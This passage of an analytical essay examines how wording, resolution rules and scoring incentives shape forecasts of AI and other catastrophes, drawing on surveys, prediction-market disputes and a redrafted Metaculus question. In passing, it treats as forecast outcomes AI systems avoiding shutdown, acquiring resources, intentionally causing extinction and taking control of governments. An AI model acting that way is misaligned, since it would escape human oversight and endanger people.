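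Wording had a much larger effect on the same surveys' questions about automation. When AI Impacts asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. When it asked when every occupation would be fully automatable, the date for a 50% chance was 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close, although a respondent might reasonably think that an occupation involves more than its tasks. Grace and colleagues conclude that if wording changes answers this much, even the combined answer of many experts to any one question is not an accurate guide. They have tested each wording of the extinction questions in only one or two waves of the survey. AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024 but had not published its results by October 2025.

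### Why listing causes raises the total

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed an explanation in 1994 for why a narrow description can seem more likely than a broad one. Under their support theory, people judge the description of an event instead of the event itself. Each description has some support, s, which is the strength of the evidence that it brings to mind. The judged probability of A, when the alternative is B, is

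P(A) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

Listing the parts of an event, which psychologists call unpacking, reminds people of possibilities they would otherwise overlook. They therefore tend to judge the list more likely than the general description. Tversky and Koehler asked students to estimate the probability of different causes for a randomly chosen death in the United States. One group put natural causes at 58%, while another group's estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes added up to 73%.

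Suppose "an AI catastrophe" has a support of 1 and "no AI catastrophe" has a support of 19, which gives a probability of 1/20, or 5%. A question writer then lists engineered viruses, autonomous weapons and loss of control as types of AI catastrophe. If these have supports of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.9, the total is 2.3 and the probability rises to 2.3/21.3, or 10.8%, even though the danger is the same. If the writer instead lists ways AI could turn out well, and this raises the support for "no AI catastrophe" from 19 to 30, the probability falls to 1/31, or 3.2%.

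AI Impacts has some evidence of the second effect. It also asked all its respondents to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes of advanced AI, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The mean for the worst outcome was 9%, compared with 16.2% for the first extinction question in the table above. The five-way question covers a broader outcome and assumes that machines as capable as people will exist, both of which should raise the estimate. One likely reason it was lower is that respondents also saw four other outcomes, three of them neutral or good.

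Unpacking may also help explain why the forecasts for separate causes in the Ragnarök series add up to more than 100%. But Steven Sloman and colleagues later found that listing atypical examples can lower an estimate, because people think about the weak examples and neglect the strong ones. The XPT's superforecasters showed no sign of the unpacking effect, since their medians for separate dangers added up to less than their median for the total.

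Dividing a catastrophe into steps usually lowers the forecast, while dividing it into causes usually raises it. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimates AI risk by multiplying the probabilities of successive premises. The first four are that people will be able to build advanced systems that plan and act (65%), that they will have strong incentives to do so (80%), that safe versions will be much harder to build (40%), and that some deployed systems will seek power in ways that do great damage (65%). Their product is 13.5%, and lowering each probability by a fifth would reduce it to 5.5%.

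A skeptic in the adversarial collaboration answered a set of questions based on Carlsmith's argument, and the product of their answers was about a hundredth of the 0.2% they had forecast directly. They had given the higher number partly because the date was so distant and partly because they disliked forecasting 0%. They then lowered their forecast only to 0.1%.

### The same people, asked about more kinds of harm

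Some large changes in forecasts are correct because the new wording asks a different question. The adversarial collaboration is the clearest example, because the same 22 people forecast several outcomes. Besides existential catastrophe, Rosenberg and colleagues asked them about a wider set of six bad outcomes by 2100. "Powerful AI" here means AI that outperforms people at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant areas.

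| Outcome by 2100 | Skeptics' median | Concerned median |
|---|---|---|
| Humans intentionally use powerful AI to cause extinction | 0.03% | 0.5% |
| Powerful AI intentionally causes extinction | 0.02% | 12% |
| Powerful AI causes extinction that neither humans nor AI systems intended | 0.01% | 3% |
| Powerful AI, or people using it, reduces the population below 50% of its 2023 level, without extinction | 1% | 5% |
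| Median well-being falls below 4 out of 10, mainly because people intentionally use AI to do great harm | 4% | 2% |
| Median well-being falls below 4 out of 10, mainly because AI lowers it without human direction | 2.5% | 1% |
| At least one of the six | 7.6% | 35% |

The two well-being outcomes also require that the population stay at or above half its 2023 level. Rosenberg and colleagues measure well-being by how people in the median country rate their lives. For 2020–22 that country was Bolivia, at about 5.7, so a score below 4 would mean that ratings had fallen a lot in much of the world.

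Most of the skeptics' 7.6% comes from futures in which nearly everyone survives but lives badly, for example under a global surveillance state. The skeptics gave those outcomes higher probabilities than the concerned group did. Someone who saw only their 0.12% forecast for existential catastrophe could easily conclude that they considered AI almost harmless.

| Question about AI, by 2100 | Skeptics | Concerned | Ratio |
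|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or unrecoverable collapse | 0.12% | 20% | 167 |
| Over 60% of humanity dies within five years | 1% | 32% | 32 |
| At least one of the six bad outcomes | 7.6% | 35% | 4.6 |

Broadening the outcome multiplied the skeptics' median by 63 and the concerned group's by less than two. The ratio between the medians fell from 167 to 4.6, but the difference between them grew from about 20 percentage points to 27. The ratio is probably the more useful measure for someone deciding whether AI deserves attention, because the new medians, 7.6% and 35%, are both high enough to justify a serious effort.

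The two questions differ in more than breadth. The wider one required powerful AI and told participants to assume that nothing else would cause extinction first. Listing six outcomes could also have raised the total, an effect known as unpacking, although the concerned group's answers don't support this. Their medians for the six outcomes add up to 23.5%, well below the 35% they gave for at least one of them happening. However, with 11 people in each group, medians can easily fail to add up.

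Forecasters can change their forecasts after rereading the same definition. One skeptic raised their probability of existential catastrophe from 0.1% to 0.3%, partly after noticing that a collapse before 2100 would count even if the last people died much later. They had missed this because they were focused on the phrase about a million years. They then lowered their forecast to 0.2% after rereading the economic criterion and realizing that output below $1 trillion implied the deaths of about 85% of humanity. Military AI and the views of AI developers also influenced these changes, but the original number was apparently due in part to a misreading.

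### Ten minutes or an hour

Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants twice how likely an existential catastrophe would be if "escalating warning shots" occurred. In this scenario, AI causes one disaster and then, within three years, another that kills at least 100,000 people or does $10 billion of damage, all by 2030. Participants spent about ten minutes on a short version of the question and about an hour on a long one, which had the same central text with clarifications about what would count.

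| Median chance of existential catastrophe if the disasters happen | Short version | Long version |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned group, from a starting forecast of 25% | 37% | 17% |
| Skeptics, from a starting forecast of 0.1% | 0.32% | 1.3% |

The concerned group treated the disasters as bad news in the short version and good news in the long one. Either reaction makes sense, because two deadly failures would be evidence that AI is dangerous and poorly controlled but might also frighten governments into acting in time. The wording of the conditional questions allowed both, since participants could estimate what the disasters would cause or what they would reveal about the world. Rosenberg and colleagues believe that most participants considered both.

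The clarifications may have changed which disasters participants imagined, for instance by excluding falls in share prices. But participants also had six times as long to think, and a few changes of mind can move the median of 11 people a long way. A second pair of questions suggests that the clarifications were not the main reason for the change, at least among the skeptics. That pair asked whether evaluators would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The skeptics' median for existential catastrophe if this happened was 0.25% in the short version and 1% in the long one, a fourfold increase almost the same as that for the first pair. Both long versions gave participants the same extra time, but their clarifications had little in common.

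### When the forecasters differ too

Comparisons between projects are the weakest evidence of how wording affects forecasts, because the people, dates and incentives usually change along with the question. For example, the forecast on Tamay's main Ragnarök question was already 35% in August 2025, while the XPT's medians for a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity by 2100 were about 9% among superforecasters and 20% among experts.

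Wording cannot easily explain why the Metaculus forecast is higher. Metaculus's net-decline test is usually harder to meet than the XPT's death count, so the same forecaster should give the Metaculus question a lower probability. The difference more likely comes from who answered and how much effort they made. XPT participants worked in teams, wrote out their reasoning and could win prizes, while anyone can enter a number on Metaculus and nobody will score it until 2100. Metaculus forecasts also vary widely. The middle half runs from 10% to 60%, so about a quarter are close to or below the superforecasters' forecast.

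Forecasters can differ this much even when the wording is identical. Hadshar reports that in the XPT, AI experts gave a 12% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, while superforecasters gave 2.13%. The five AI experts who were best at predicting other participants' forecasts had a median of 3%. A reader who compared the 12% with a superforecaster's answer to a different question could mistake a difference between groups for an effect of wording.

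Such comparisons can be misleading, as nuclear forecasts show. Harvard Kennedy School's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war* (2025) reports median probabilities of 5% among experts and 1% among superforecasters for a nuclear catastrophe that kills at least 10 million people by 2045. In the XPT, superforecasters gave a 1.83% probability to nuclear weapons killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2050. The XPT's death threshold is about 80 times as high, yet the superforecasters' probability is higher there too.

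The longer horizon explains only part of the difference. Spread evenly over each horizon, the XPT forecast implies a risk of about 0.07% a year and the later nuclear study about 0.05%. No single forecaster could consistently hold both views, because any war that kills 800 million people also kills 10 million. But the XPT's 88 superforecasters made their forecasts in the months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, while the nuclear study surveyed 41 in 2024. The two groups may have viewed the danger differently, so the comparison is not evidence that a higher threshold makes people more worried.

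Answers to an adapted question may not be comparable with answers to the original. At a Harvard event on AI risk, the audience answered a version of AI Impacts' first extinction question, and the median answer fell in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% among AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) lists several possible reasons for the difference: the audience had chosen to attend, the organizers had added the word "unimpeded" in parentheses, respondents picked from ranges instead of writing a number, and AI had advanced for more than two years since the researchers answered. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much the added word changed the answers, if it changed them at all.

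In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) kept the exact original wording but asked language models instead of researchers. The median among 241 models was 10%, twice the researchers' median. The middle 90% of models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the middle 90% of researchers. The models have probably learned from the same published surveys, so their agreement is not evidence that the question is clear. About 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters.

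### Testing two wordings before using one

A question writer can measure the effect of wording by randomly splitting a group of forecasters in half and giving each half a different version of the question. The versions should differ in only one respect, and everyone should answer at the same time, with the same instructions. On a public platform, the writer also needs to hide other people's forecasts from each forecaster until they have answered. Otherwise both halves will move toward whatever number appears first.

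It helps to work out beforehand how far apart the answers should be. Suppose one version asks whether a disaster will kill 10% of humanity within five years, and the other asks whether the population will fall by 10%. At current birth rates, a slow disaster would have to kill about 14% to meet the second test. If large disasters become rarer in proportion to their size, a group that gives 10% to the deaths version should give about 7% to the population version, or somewhat more if it expects sudden disasters or falling births. Equal medians would suggest that people had overlooked the difference between the versions, while a higher median for the population version would suggest that they had misunderstood it.

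The number of people needed depends on how much they disagree. Forecasts of rare events are easiest to compare as log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), because this scale treats a change from 0.1% to 0.2% as about as large as one from 10% to 18%. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference δ at the usual 5% significance level, each version needs roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

people, where σ is the standard deviation of their log odds. The individual forecasts that Rosenberg and colleagues published give a σ of about 1.0 for the concerned group and 3.4 for the skeptics. Detecting a wording that doubles the odds (δ = 0.69) would take about 36 people per version in a group like the concerned one, but about 390 in a group like the skeptics. Distinguishing 7% from 10% would take about 110 per version even among people who disagree as little as the concerned group.

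Few forecasting projects can recruit that many experts, and tests on small groups can detect only large effects. A result of "no significant difference" from such a test is weak evidence that the wording has no effect. A public survey can be big enough, but the public may react to wording more strongly than experts do. Writers also need a rule for answers of 0%, which have no log odds. They can replace each 0% with a small number chosen in advance, or compare the ranks of the answers instead.

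Showing people the other version after they answer makes the test more informative. If they change their forecast and can say which words made the difference, they see a real distinction between the two events. If they say both versions mean the same thing, but the two halves gave different forecasts, the wording influenced them without their noticing. Asking everyone both questions from the start would hide this, because most people would make their answers match.

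Interviewing a few people first can catch plain misunderstandings. AI Impacts has test respondents talk through what they think each question means as they answer it. Language models can provide another quick check. Kauk collected more than 3,000 answers from them in a single day, but they can repeat a familiar poll result even when the wording has changed. They are more useful for listing the ways someone might read a clause than for estimating how much it would change human forecasts.

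## Finding and closing the ambiguities forecasters can exploit

A forecaster who knows no more about the world than anyone else can still earn a better score, or more money, by knowing how the resolver will read the question or what happens to the forecasts if nobody can resolve it. Almost all the evidence for this comes from betting markets on smaller events, where disputes end fairly quickly and leave records. Catastrophe questions offer the same opportunities, but nobody has shown that forecasters exploit them.

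### Betting on the ruling

In 2025 Polymarket ran a market on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit. He then appeared in Europe in an outfit that some people called a suit and others did not. A few hours before the final decision, 404 Media's *Polymarket Gamblers Go to War Over Whether Zelenskyy Wore a Suit* reported that more than $160 million depended on the definition. The first answer was YES, but it changed to NO after nine days of disputes.

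Total trading reached $242 million, according to The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves*, and more than 57% of that came in the last six days, when the market should already have closed. Traders therefore bet about $138 million after photographs of the outfit were public. They were forecasting how the holders of UMA tokens, who vote on disputed Polymarket questions, would rule. The most useful evidence for that was the same voters' decision in May that a similar outfit was not a suit.

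A voter with enough tokens can also change the ruling. In March 2025 a Polymarket question on whether Ukraine would agree to an American mineral deal resolved YES, although the two countries had reached no agreement. Web3 Is Going Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution* reports that one large token holder swayed the vote. Trading on the question had totaled about $7 million. Polymarket acknowledged that the result went against its users' expectations but refused refunds.

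Liu and colleagues explain how such a vote could pay. Once the true answer is clear, shares in the losing answer cost almost nothing. Someone who buys 100,000 shares at 2 cents each, for $2,000, collects $100,000 if the vote goes the wrong way. They accept that their proposed penalties for wrong votes would not work on ambiguous questions, such as the one about the suit, because those questions have no correct answer to judge votes against. To reduce ambiguity before a market is settled, they recommend clearer wording, named data sources, cutoff times, rules for edge cases and timely clarifications.

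Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, counted 1,604 disputes among 159,447 proposed answers on Polymarket, or about 1%. But a question about whether AI caused a famine would be much more likely to be disputed than one about an election or a football score.

### Fine print that departs from the title

On January 3, 2026, American special forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas. The raid killed 75 people, according to Quartz's *Polymarket says US raid Venezuela not invasion*, and President Trump then spoke of "running" the country. Polymarket had markets on when the United States would "invade" Venezuela. Their rule, reproduced in Accrue's *Will the U.S. invade Venezuela by...?*, required "a military offensive intended to establish control over any portion of Venezuela".

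Polymarket said that a mission to capture one man did not qualify, and the price of YES fell below 5%. The January market, which had attracted $8.4 million in trading, resolved NO. At least one trader held positions that would have been worth nearly half a million dollars if it had resolved YES, according to DeFi Rate's *Polymarket Sparks Outrage, Settling $10.5M Venezuela Invasion Market as ‘No’*.

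Nobody disagreed about what the soldiers had done. Someone who had read the rule could bet against people who had read only the title. The ruling is defensible, because seizing a president differs from taking territory. But the word "intended" made the answer depend on the American government's motives, and Trump's remark gave the losing side a reasonable argument.

A dispute over one Kalshi market concerned the way a leader left office. The market was on whether Ali Khamenei would be "out" as Iran's Supreme Leader before March 1, 2026. American and Israeli strikes killed him on February 28. Chepkova (2026), in *‘Khamenei Out’ Market Becomes Legal Headache for Kalshi*, reports that Kalshi settled the $50 million market under a "death carve-out", a rule that treats leaving office by dying differently from leaving it in other ways. Two customers filed a class action in a federal court in California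 (*Risch v Kalshi complaint*, 2026). They are seeking $54 million, according to CP24's *Kalshi sued over ouster of Iran leader prediction market* (2026), and allege that Kalshi invoked the exception only after Khamenei was dead.

However the court rules, the exception removed one of the most likely ways for the event to happen. American forces had been building up in the region for months, and the complaint argues that this attracted customers to the market. A catastrophe question can have the same fault. If its title refers to an AI catastrophe but its resolution criteria exclude negligence, a forecaster who reads both will enter a much lower probability than one who reads only the title, even if they agree about AI.

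The Ragnarök question on AI has a milder version of this problem, because its title refers to a "failure-mode" but its criteria refer only to "deployment". In a March 2025 copy of the question, the Metaculus median from 384 forecasters was 30%, and the middle half of forecasts ranged from 10% to 66.6%. Some of that spread may come from forecasters reading different parts of the question, but no one has tested this, and disagreement about AI itself could easily produce a range as wide.

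### Arguing for a reading afterward

Polymarket also had a market on Khamenei, with more than $115 million in bets, but there the dispute was over whether he was out by February 28. Three days later, the platform had still not paid anyone. Bloomberg's *Polymarket Bettors in Limbo as Khamenei’s Time of Death Debated* (2026) describes traders arguing over the timeline of the attack in a last attempt to protect their profits. This is the clearest documented case of lobbying in these disputes, since traders argued for the timeline that would pay them.

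In another case, traders sued after Polymarket resolved NO on whether the company Strategy sold Bitcoin in May 2026. Strategy made the sale before the market's deadline but disclosed it afterward. Catastrophe questions will nearly always raise the same issue, because death toll estimates appear years after the deaths.

Lobbying is most profitable while somebody can still change the rules. Polymarket may publish clarifications while a market is open, and Nechepurenko found 1,549 of them. He paired clarifications with the automated requests for an answer that they affected. In 83% of the 1,711 pairs, the clarification came after the request was made but before anyone had proposed an answer. The records do not show who asked for these changes or whether any trader benefited. Most may have been sensible repairs, but a clarification can be worth a great deal to one side, as the fall in the Venezuela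 price showed.

### Should an unclear case resolve void or at 50%?

The creator of Manifold's question on AI incidents planned to resolve a year as N/A if its only candidate was a borderline case. A trader asked for it to resolve to a percentage instead. An N/A reverses all trades, so people who had bought early and sold at a profit would lose that profit, even though the outcome could reasonably be called partway between YES and NO.

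The trader's example was an incident in which people had failed to check on an AI system as their contract required, which the creator considered a clear YES. He was less sure about AI that follows orders. If terrorists used ChatGPT to invent a much more powerful kind of bomb, he would answer YES, but if they used it to build an ordinary bomb that they could have made from a manual, he would answer NO. He was willing to consider resolving at 50% in cases he could not decide, but thought a finer percentage based on AI's involvement would be too subjective.

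Whether borderline cases are voided or resolved at 50% affects what a forecaster should enter. Suppose a forecaster gives a clear AI incident a probability of 10%, a borderline one 20%, and neither 70%. If borderline cases are void, only the other 80% of the probability counts, and the best forecast is 10/80, or 12.5%. If they resolve at 50%, the best forecast is 10% + 0.5 × 20%, or 20%. Neither number is the probability of an AI incident as most readers would understand it.

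A 50% rule also gives traders a reason to look for badly written questions. On Polymarket, an answer of "unknown" pays each side half. A trader who gives an event a 2% chance, and an "unknown" ruling a 10% chance, should pay up to 7 cents for a YES share, and 5 of those cents come from the possible "unknown" ruling. In ordinary markets this is a poor strategy, because very few markets reach a vote, and only 68 (2%) of the 3,323 votes that Liu and colleagues examined ended in "unknown". There is no evidence that anyone has traded this way on a catastrophe question, although the strategy would be most likely to work on questions about the cause of a disaster.

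### Forecasting low because nobody collects

If civilization collapses, no one will score the forecasts. Forecasters who expect this can ignore the outcomes in which they gave collapse too low a probability.

Suppose that a forecaster believes a catastrophe has probability p, and that a fraction s of YES outcomes leave the platform able to score them. NO outcomes always get a score. With the logarithmic score, entering q gives an expected score of

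s p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q).

If s is zero, only the second term remains, and it is highest at q = 0. A forecaster who believes 10% then has an expected score of 0 for entering 0%, compared with −0.095 for entering 10%. In general, setting the derivative to zero gives

q = s p / (s p + 1 − p).

If half of YES outcomes get a score, the forecaster who believes 10% should enter 0.05/0.95, or about 5.3%.

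| Share of YES outcomes that get a score | Best entry for a belief of 10% | Best entry for a belief of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10% | 50% |
| Half | 5.3% | 33% |
| One in ten | 1.1% | 9.1% |
| None | 0% | 0% |

The best entries are the same under any other proper scoring rule, because forecasters maximize their expected score by reporting the probability of YES given that the question is scored. Voiding a question therefore has the same effect as the platform not surviving to score it. If a resolver would void half of all catastrophes because their cause was unclear, the best entry for a belief of 10% is again 5.3%, even if every forecaster and computer survives.

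The incentive is strong only when almost no YES outcome gets a score. If half do, entering the honest 10% gives an expected score of −0.210, and entering 5.3% gives −0.196. Few people would bother to lie for 0.014 points. Most of today's forecasters will also be dead by 2100, so they may care little about the score either way.

Active Metaculus users have described others joking about giving low probabilities on extinction questions, since nobody gets a score if everyone is dead, and they disagree about whether it is only a joke. But if the habit were common, the forecast for a 10% fall in population by 2100 would hardly be as high as 35%. The habit is harder to rule out on extinction questions, where a YES outcome can never be scored.

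The Ragnarök question on AI has a different problem. It is conditional on a catastrophe, so it is scored only if one happens and the platform survives. Suppose AI causes 25% of catastrophes, and the platform survives 30% of those but 60% of the others. AI would then have caused 14% of the catastrophes that lead to a score (0.075 out of 0.525). A forecaster who wanted the best score would enter 14% while believing 25%.

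Scoring rules can push forecasts upward too. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) proves that the rule used by Good Judgment Open and some other platforms was not proper, meaning that forecasters with correct beliefs could sometimes expect a better score by entering a much higher probability. Better question wording would not have fixed this, because the flaw was in the scoring rule.

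### What XPT participants remember

XPT participants wrote little about gaming in their own accounts. One participant, Damien Laird, mostly regrets the format. He doubted that comment threads could handle such complicated topics and wished he could have set up calls to find out where people disagreed. He thinks a plain Brier score makes the most sense in tournaments where everyone answers every question. On an open platform, forecasters can pick the easy ones. A forecaster who entered 1% on twenty disasters that are very unlikely to happen this year would get an excellent average score without providing any useful information.

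Other participants remember carelessness. Some forecasters gave an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible, and one estimated that fewer than a hundred more people would ever live. A biology expert said they went along with the prevailing AI forecasts because they knew too little about AI to add much. Hadshar reports that the XPT scored its long-range questions by how well people predicted one another's forecasts, so copying the group was also a good way to score well. An organizer could not have told from the forecasts alone whether someone copied the group to score well or for lack of knowledge.

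### A redraft of the Ragnarök AI question

A writer can find many of these gaps by giving a draft to two people. One looks for an event that everybody would call an AI catastrophe but that would resolve NO, and the other looks for an event that nobody would call an AI catastrophe but that would resolve YES. The redraft below tries to close the gaps found this way and in the disputes above.

> **Before 2100, will a disaster that AI caused or made possible kill at least 10% of humanity within five years?**

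The title describes the event that the criteria cover, so someone who reads only the title will not be far wrong. It drops the term "failure-mode". It also drops the condition that a catastrophe occurs, so the question resolves NO and is scored if the century passes without one. A reader who wants the original conditional forecast can divide this question's probability by that of a companion question that covers catastrophes from any cause. If these are 4% and 16%, the forecast is a 25% chance that AI would be responsible if a catastrophe occurred.

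> **Toll.** The toll is the number of excess deaths from all causes in any five consecutive years from January 1, 2027 to December 31, 2099. The five years may begin before the disaster does. The toll includes the deaths of people born during the five years, and it must be at least 10% of the number of people alive when the period began. If several periods qualify, the one with the most excess deaths counts.

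Counting deaths means that births can't offset the losses from a slow disaster. Because deaths from all causes are counted together, nobody has to sort victims by cause to determine whether a catastrophe occurred. The fixed end date excludes some disasters that begin in the late 2090s, but it avoids arguments about when a disaster began.

> **Figure.** The toll is the central figure in the World Health Organization's latest estimate available five years after the period ends, or the midpoint if that estimate gives only a range. If the organization has published no estimate, the toll comes from the UN Population Division or, if it has none either, the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation. If none of them has an estimate, the panel decides whether the toll probably reached 10%.

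This fixes the choice of estimate before anyone knows which one favors them. It also settles the issue in the Strategy lawsuit, since deaths count by the date people died, even if the estimate comes later.

> **AI.** An AI system is software whose behavior comes mainly from training on data rather than from rules people wrote. A system counts whether it malfunctioned, pursued its own goals or did what someone asked, regardless of whether its developer had released it or anyone was negligent.

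The definition is broad because people would dispute words such as "advanced". It includes systems too simple to matter, but the cause clause rules them out. The rest of the wording removes exceptions that could exclude the most likely routes to a catastrophe, as the death carve-out did. Anyone who wants separate estimates for misuse and malfunction can ask forecasters to split their answer.

> **Cause.** AI caused the catastrophe if, more probably than not, (a) without the contribution of AI systems, the toll would have stayed below 10% and at least a tenth of the victims would have lived, or (b) that contribution alone would have brought the toll to 10%. The scenario without AI assumes that people and ordinary software had done the work given to those systems during the ten years before the first excess deaths, as well as they could, and that essential services had kept running. It excludes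 any disaster that would have happened only if this one had not. AI did not cause the catastrophe if it changed only when or where the catastrophe happened.

The test applies to the whole catastrophe, so AI can qualify as a cause by making a war or an epidemic much deadlier. Requiring that a tenth of the victims would have lived without AI excludes trivial contributions to a toll just above the threshold. The alternative test covers cases where two disasters occurred and each would have been enough on its own.

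Replacing AI with people in the counterfactual means the panel doesn't have to imagine a world whose power grids have suddenly stopped. The ten-year limit is a compromise between a one-year limit, which would miss an AI failure that depleted food reserves two years before a war, and no limit, which would let the panel imagine changes to fifty years of history. The clause's main weakness is that it could still miss harm that builds up over several decades.

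> A panel of seven people applies these rules by majority vote. No more than two members may share a country or an employer. None may work for an AI developer or have a forecast or a bet on this question. AI systems may help with research but may not vote. Metaculus appoints the panel. If Metaculus cannot, the surviving members do. If no members survive, the national science academies of Brazil, India, New Zealand and Switzerland may appoint a panel, in that order.

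The mineral-deal vote is why people with a stake are excluded. A simple majority matches the standard of "more probably than not" better than an 80% rule would. The academies are on four continents, which improves the odds that at least one can act.

> **The panel may not void the question.** It must answer YES or NO, however uncertain the cause. If nobody has formed a panel by December 31, 2110, the question closes without an answer. Forecasters should answer as if a competent panel will decide.

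If unclear catastrophes do not count, forecasters have an incentive to forecast low. Forcing an answer removes that incentive, though the answer will sometimes be wrong. The final sentence explains what the number means, but it relies on forecasters to be honest without rewarding them for it.

> **Clarifications.** A clarification does not apply to any disaster that began before its publication.

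Under this rule, people can still argue before the panel, but they can't get the criteria changed in their favor. The drawback is that even genuine mistakes in the wording will stand.

> **Interim scores.** Every five years, Metaculus asks a new, randomly chosen group of skilled forecasters to estimate the risk over the time remaining, and scores each forecast against their median answer.

Forecasters then get most of their scores before any catastrophe. If someone believes the risk is 10% by 2100 and spreads it evenly over 73 years, the chance of a catastrophe in the next five is about 0.7%. If none occurs in those five years, the remaining risk is about 9.3%. A forecaster who expects the new group to agree does best by entering 9.3%, far closer to the truth than 0%. Like all reciprocal scoring, this rewards agreement whether or not the shared forecast is right. Karger and colleagues propose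 such measures as a supplement to ordinary accuracy scores, and any answer from the panel would still count.

### Four tests of the redraft

**AI-assisted bioterrorism.** A small group uses an AI system to design a virus that kills 12% of humanity. The panel estimates that the group's best effort without AI would have killed 2%. That toll is below the threshold, and five-sixths of the victims would have lived, so the question resolves YES. Under the original wording, "resulting principally from" AI, half the panel might reasonably have named the terrorists as the principal cause.

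If the group had included expert virologists who would have finished the same virus a few months later without AI, then AI changed only the date, and the question resolves NO. The Manifold creator made a similar distinction between a new kind of bomb and one built from a manual. This can be hard to judge, because the panel might have only some chat logs and a dead suspect's notebooks as evidence, and seven honest panelists could split four to three.

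The question resolves NO if AI systems permanently take control of every government and army but nobody dies. Many people would consider this the worst outcome on the list, but the question's title uses the word "kill", so it doesn't mislead forecasters.

Adding "or permanently disempowers humanity" to the criteria would be a mistake, because a panel in 2100 will struggle to decide whether AI rule is permanent. Traders have had the same trouble with a new treaty. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck* (Dina, 2026) reports that the question was stuck in June 2026 because an interim agreement might not count as "permanent".

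A separate question about human control can specify a date: "On January 1, 2100, could people shut down the most powerful AI systems if most of them wanted to?" A panel could investigate that unless the AI systems prevented it. The question does not cover whether people would ever regain control. Adding its probability to the probability from the question about deaths could count a violent takeover twice.

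If the toll is estimated at 8% to 12% and the World Health Organization gives a central estimate of 9.7%, the answer is NO. If its central estimate is 10.2%, the panel goes on to consider the cause. If only the range is available, its midpoint of exactly 10% satisfies "at least 10%". The true toll is as uncertain as before, but nobody can profit by promoting a favorite estimate.

The cause clause matters most. If exactly 10% of humanity died, one fewer death would have kept the toll below the threshold. Under a simple but-for test, a single fatal crash of a self-driving truck would therefore make AI the cause of the catastrophe. The redraft requires AI to account for at least a tenth of the deaths, which in this case is 1% of humanity, or about 83 million people at today's population.

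Suppose Metaculus closes in 2060, the panelists have all died of old age by 2090, and an epidemic kills 11% of humanity in 2091. Brazil's academy can appoint a new panel, and if it fails to, three other academies can, so the question still resolves normally, though late.

Suppose the disaster comes in 2050 and kills 95% of humanity. By 2110 the survivors have no academies and probably no interest in the question, so it closes without an answer. Forecasters who entered 0% never receive the very bad final score they earned. But the interim scores in 2032, 2037, 2042 and 2047 would each have penalized them for entering 0% while skilled forecasters were entering 10%.
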